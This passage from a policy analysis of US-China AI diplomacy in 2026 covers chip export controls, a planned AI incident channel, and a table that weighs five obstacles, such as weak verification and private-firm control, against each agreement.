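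China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had strong options, including reviving its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had suspended that ban until later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the same article, expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls from January.

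Companies can still buy Nvidia's licence-controlled H200 chip for use in China. Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would not mind selling it none, although he recognized that China would then make its own.

The rule did not stop the presidents from talking about AI. This gives some support to MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the dialogue to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The presidents could disagree about chips and still agree on a point about human control. But that point was very general, and a dispute over chips could do more damage to a channel that depends on officials sharing sensitive details.

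Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent's remarks are consistent with this view. He said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. China can accept this arrangement for warnings, but it has much less reason to accept it for limits on frontier models.

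### Is this the most the relationship allows?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA's summary of his remarks. He still sees some use in the dialogue, since it could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

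Others expect more cooperation. In May 2026 Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. The paper argues that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

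The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. They have existed for more than 25 years, but China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. Regular meetings like these can stop when the two armed forces most need them. An incident channel would have to keep working during such a dispute.

Some of the optimists agree with McGuire more than they seem to. A Tsinghua University expert quoted by Concordia AI calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends technical exchanges on testing, exercises based on possible accidents, and work on shared terms. Melanie Sisson of Brookings did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two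 governments may want to begin with something easier, such as farm trade, because early results can build trust.

The record since September favours McGuire so far. The two governments issued new statements in Shenzhen, but neither published a commitment to any duty it had previously refused. It would be evidence against him if China confirmed the military understanding in writing, or if the two governments agreed on a definition of an incident. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent predicted would be stronger evidence, because each government would have to show the other something it knows.

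### Which obstacles did the agreements avoid?

The table lists five obstacles: there is no separable hazard, safety is mixed with capability, private companies control the technology, the harm is disputed, and verification is weak. If these obstacles do hinder agreement, the two governments should agree most easily where few of them arise.

| Item | Obstacles it avoids | Obstacles it meets |
|---|---|---|
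| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No separable hazard, mixed safety and capability, private firms, disputed harm: governments own the weapons, and the promise is cheap and reveals no methods | Weak verification: neither side can inspect the other's command system |
| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | All five, as long as officials only exchange views | Mixed safety and capability, if they go on to discuss how to test models |
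| Incident channel, September 2026 | Disputed harm, because it carries news of events, not forecasts; much of the verification problem, because the recipient can check its own computers | No separable hazard: the governments have not defined an incident. Private firms: they hold most of the information |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026, on Bessent's account only | Mixed safety and capability; disputed harm; mostly private firms, since armies decide how to use the models they buy | No separable hazard: "major" and "involved" have no agreed meaning. Weak verification |
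| Exchange of testing methods, which Bessent expected in November 2026 | Most of the verification problem, because each side can try a method on its own models | Mixed safety and capability. Private firms: they have many of the best tests |
| "Joint guardrails", which Trump announced in November 2026 | Unknown until the governments say what they are | All five, if they limit frontier models |

The first row shows that weak verification does not always prevent an agreement, at least when neither government wants to do what the agreement forbids. Weak verification should be a bigger obstacle to a military rule that covers weapons both armies want.

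The presidents agreed to the incident channel in principle. Two of the main unfinished tasks are defining an incident and getting information from companies, the same two obstacles the table lists for the channel. This is better evidence for the obstacles than the two governments' choice of easy subjects, which cautious governments would probably have made anyway. The evidence is still thin, because officials have had only ten weeks and may have been busy with tariffs.

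No item on the list has required either country to give up a model, a chip or a customer. The five obstacles may not be the main reason the agreements have demanded so little. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he would presumably have felt the same even if inspectors could verify everything. At his press conference after Shenzhen he said, "Whoever wins SI wins." In the game of restraint described earlier, this means that V, the prize for racing alone, is enormous. A president who believes this would hold back only if he also thought that racing greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.
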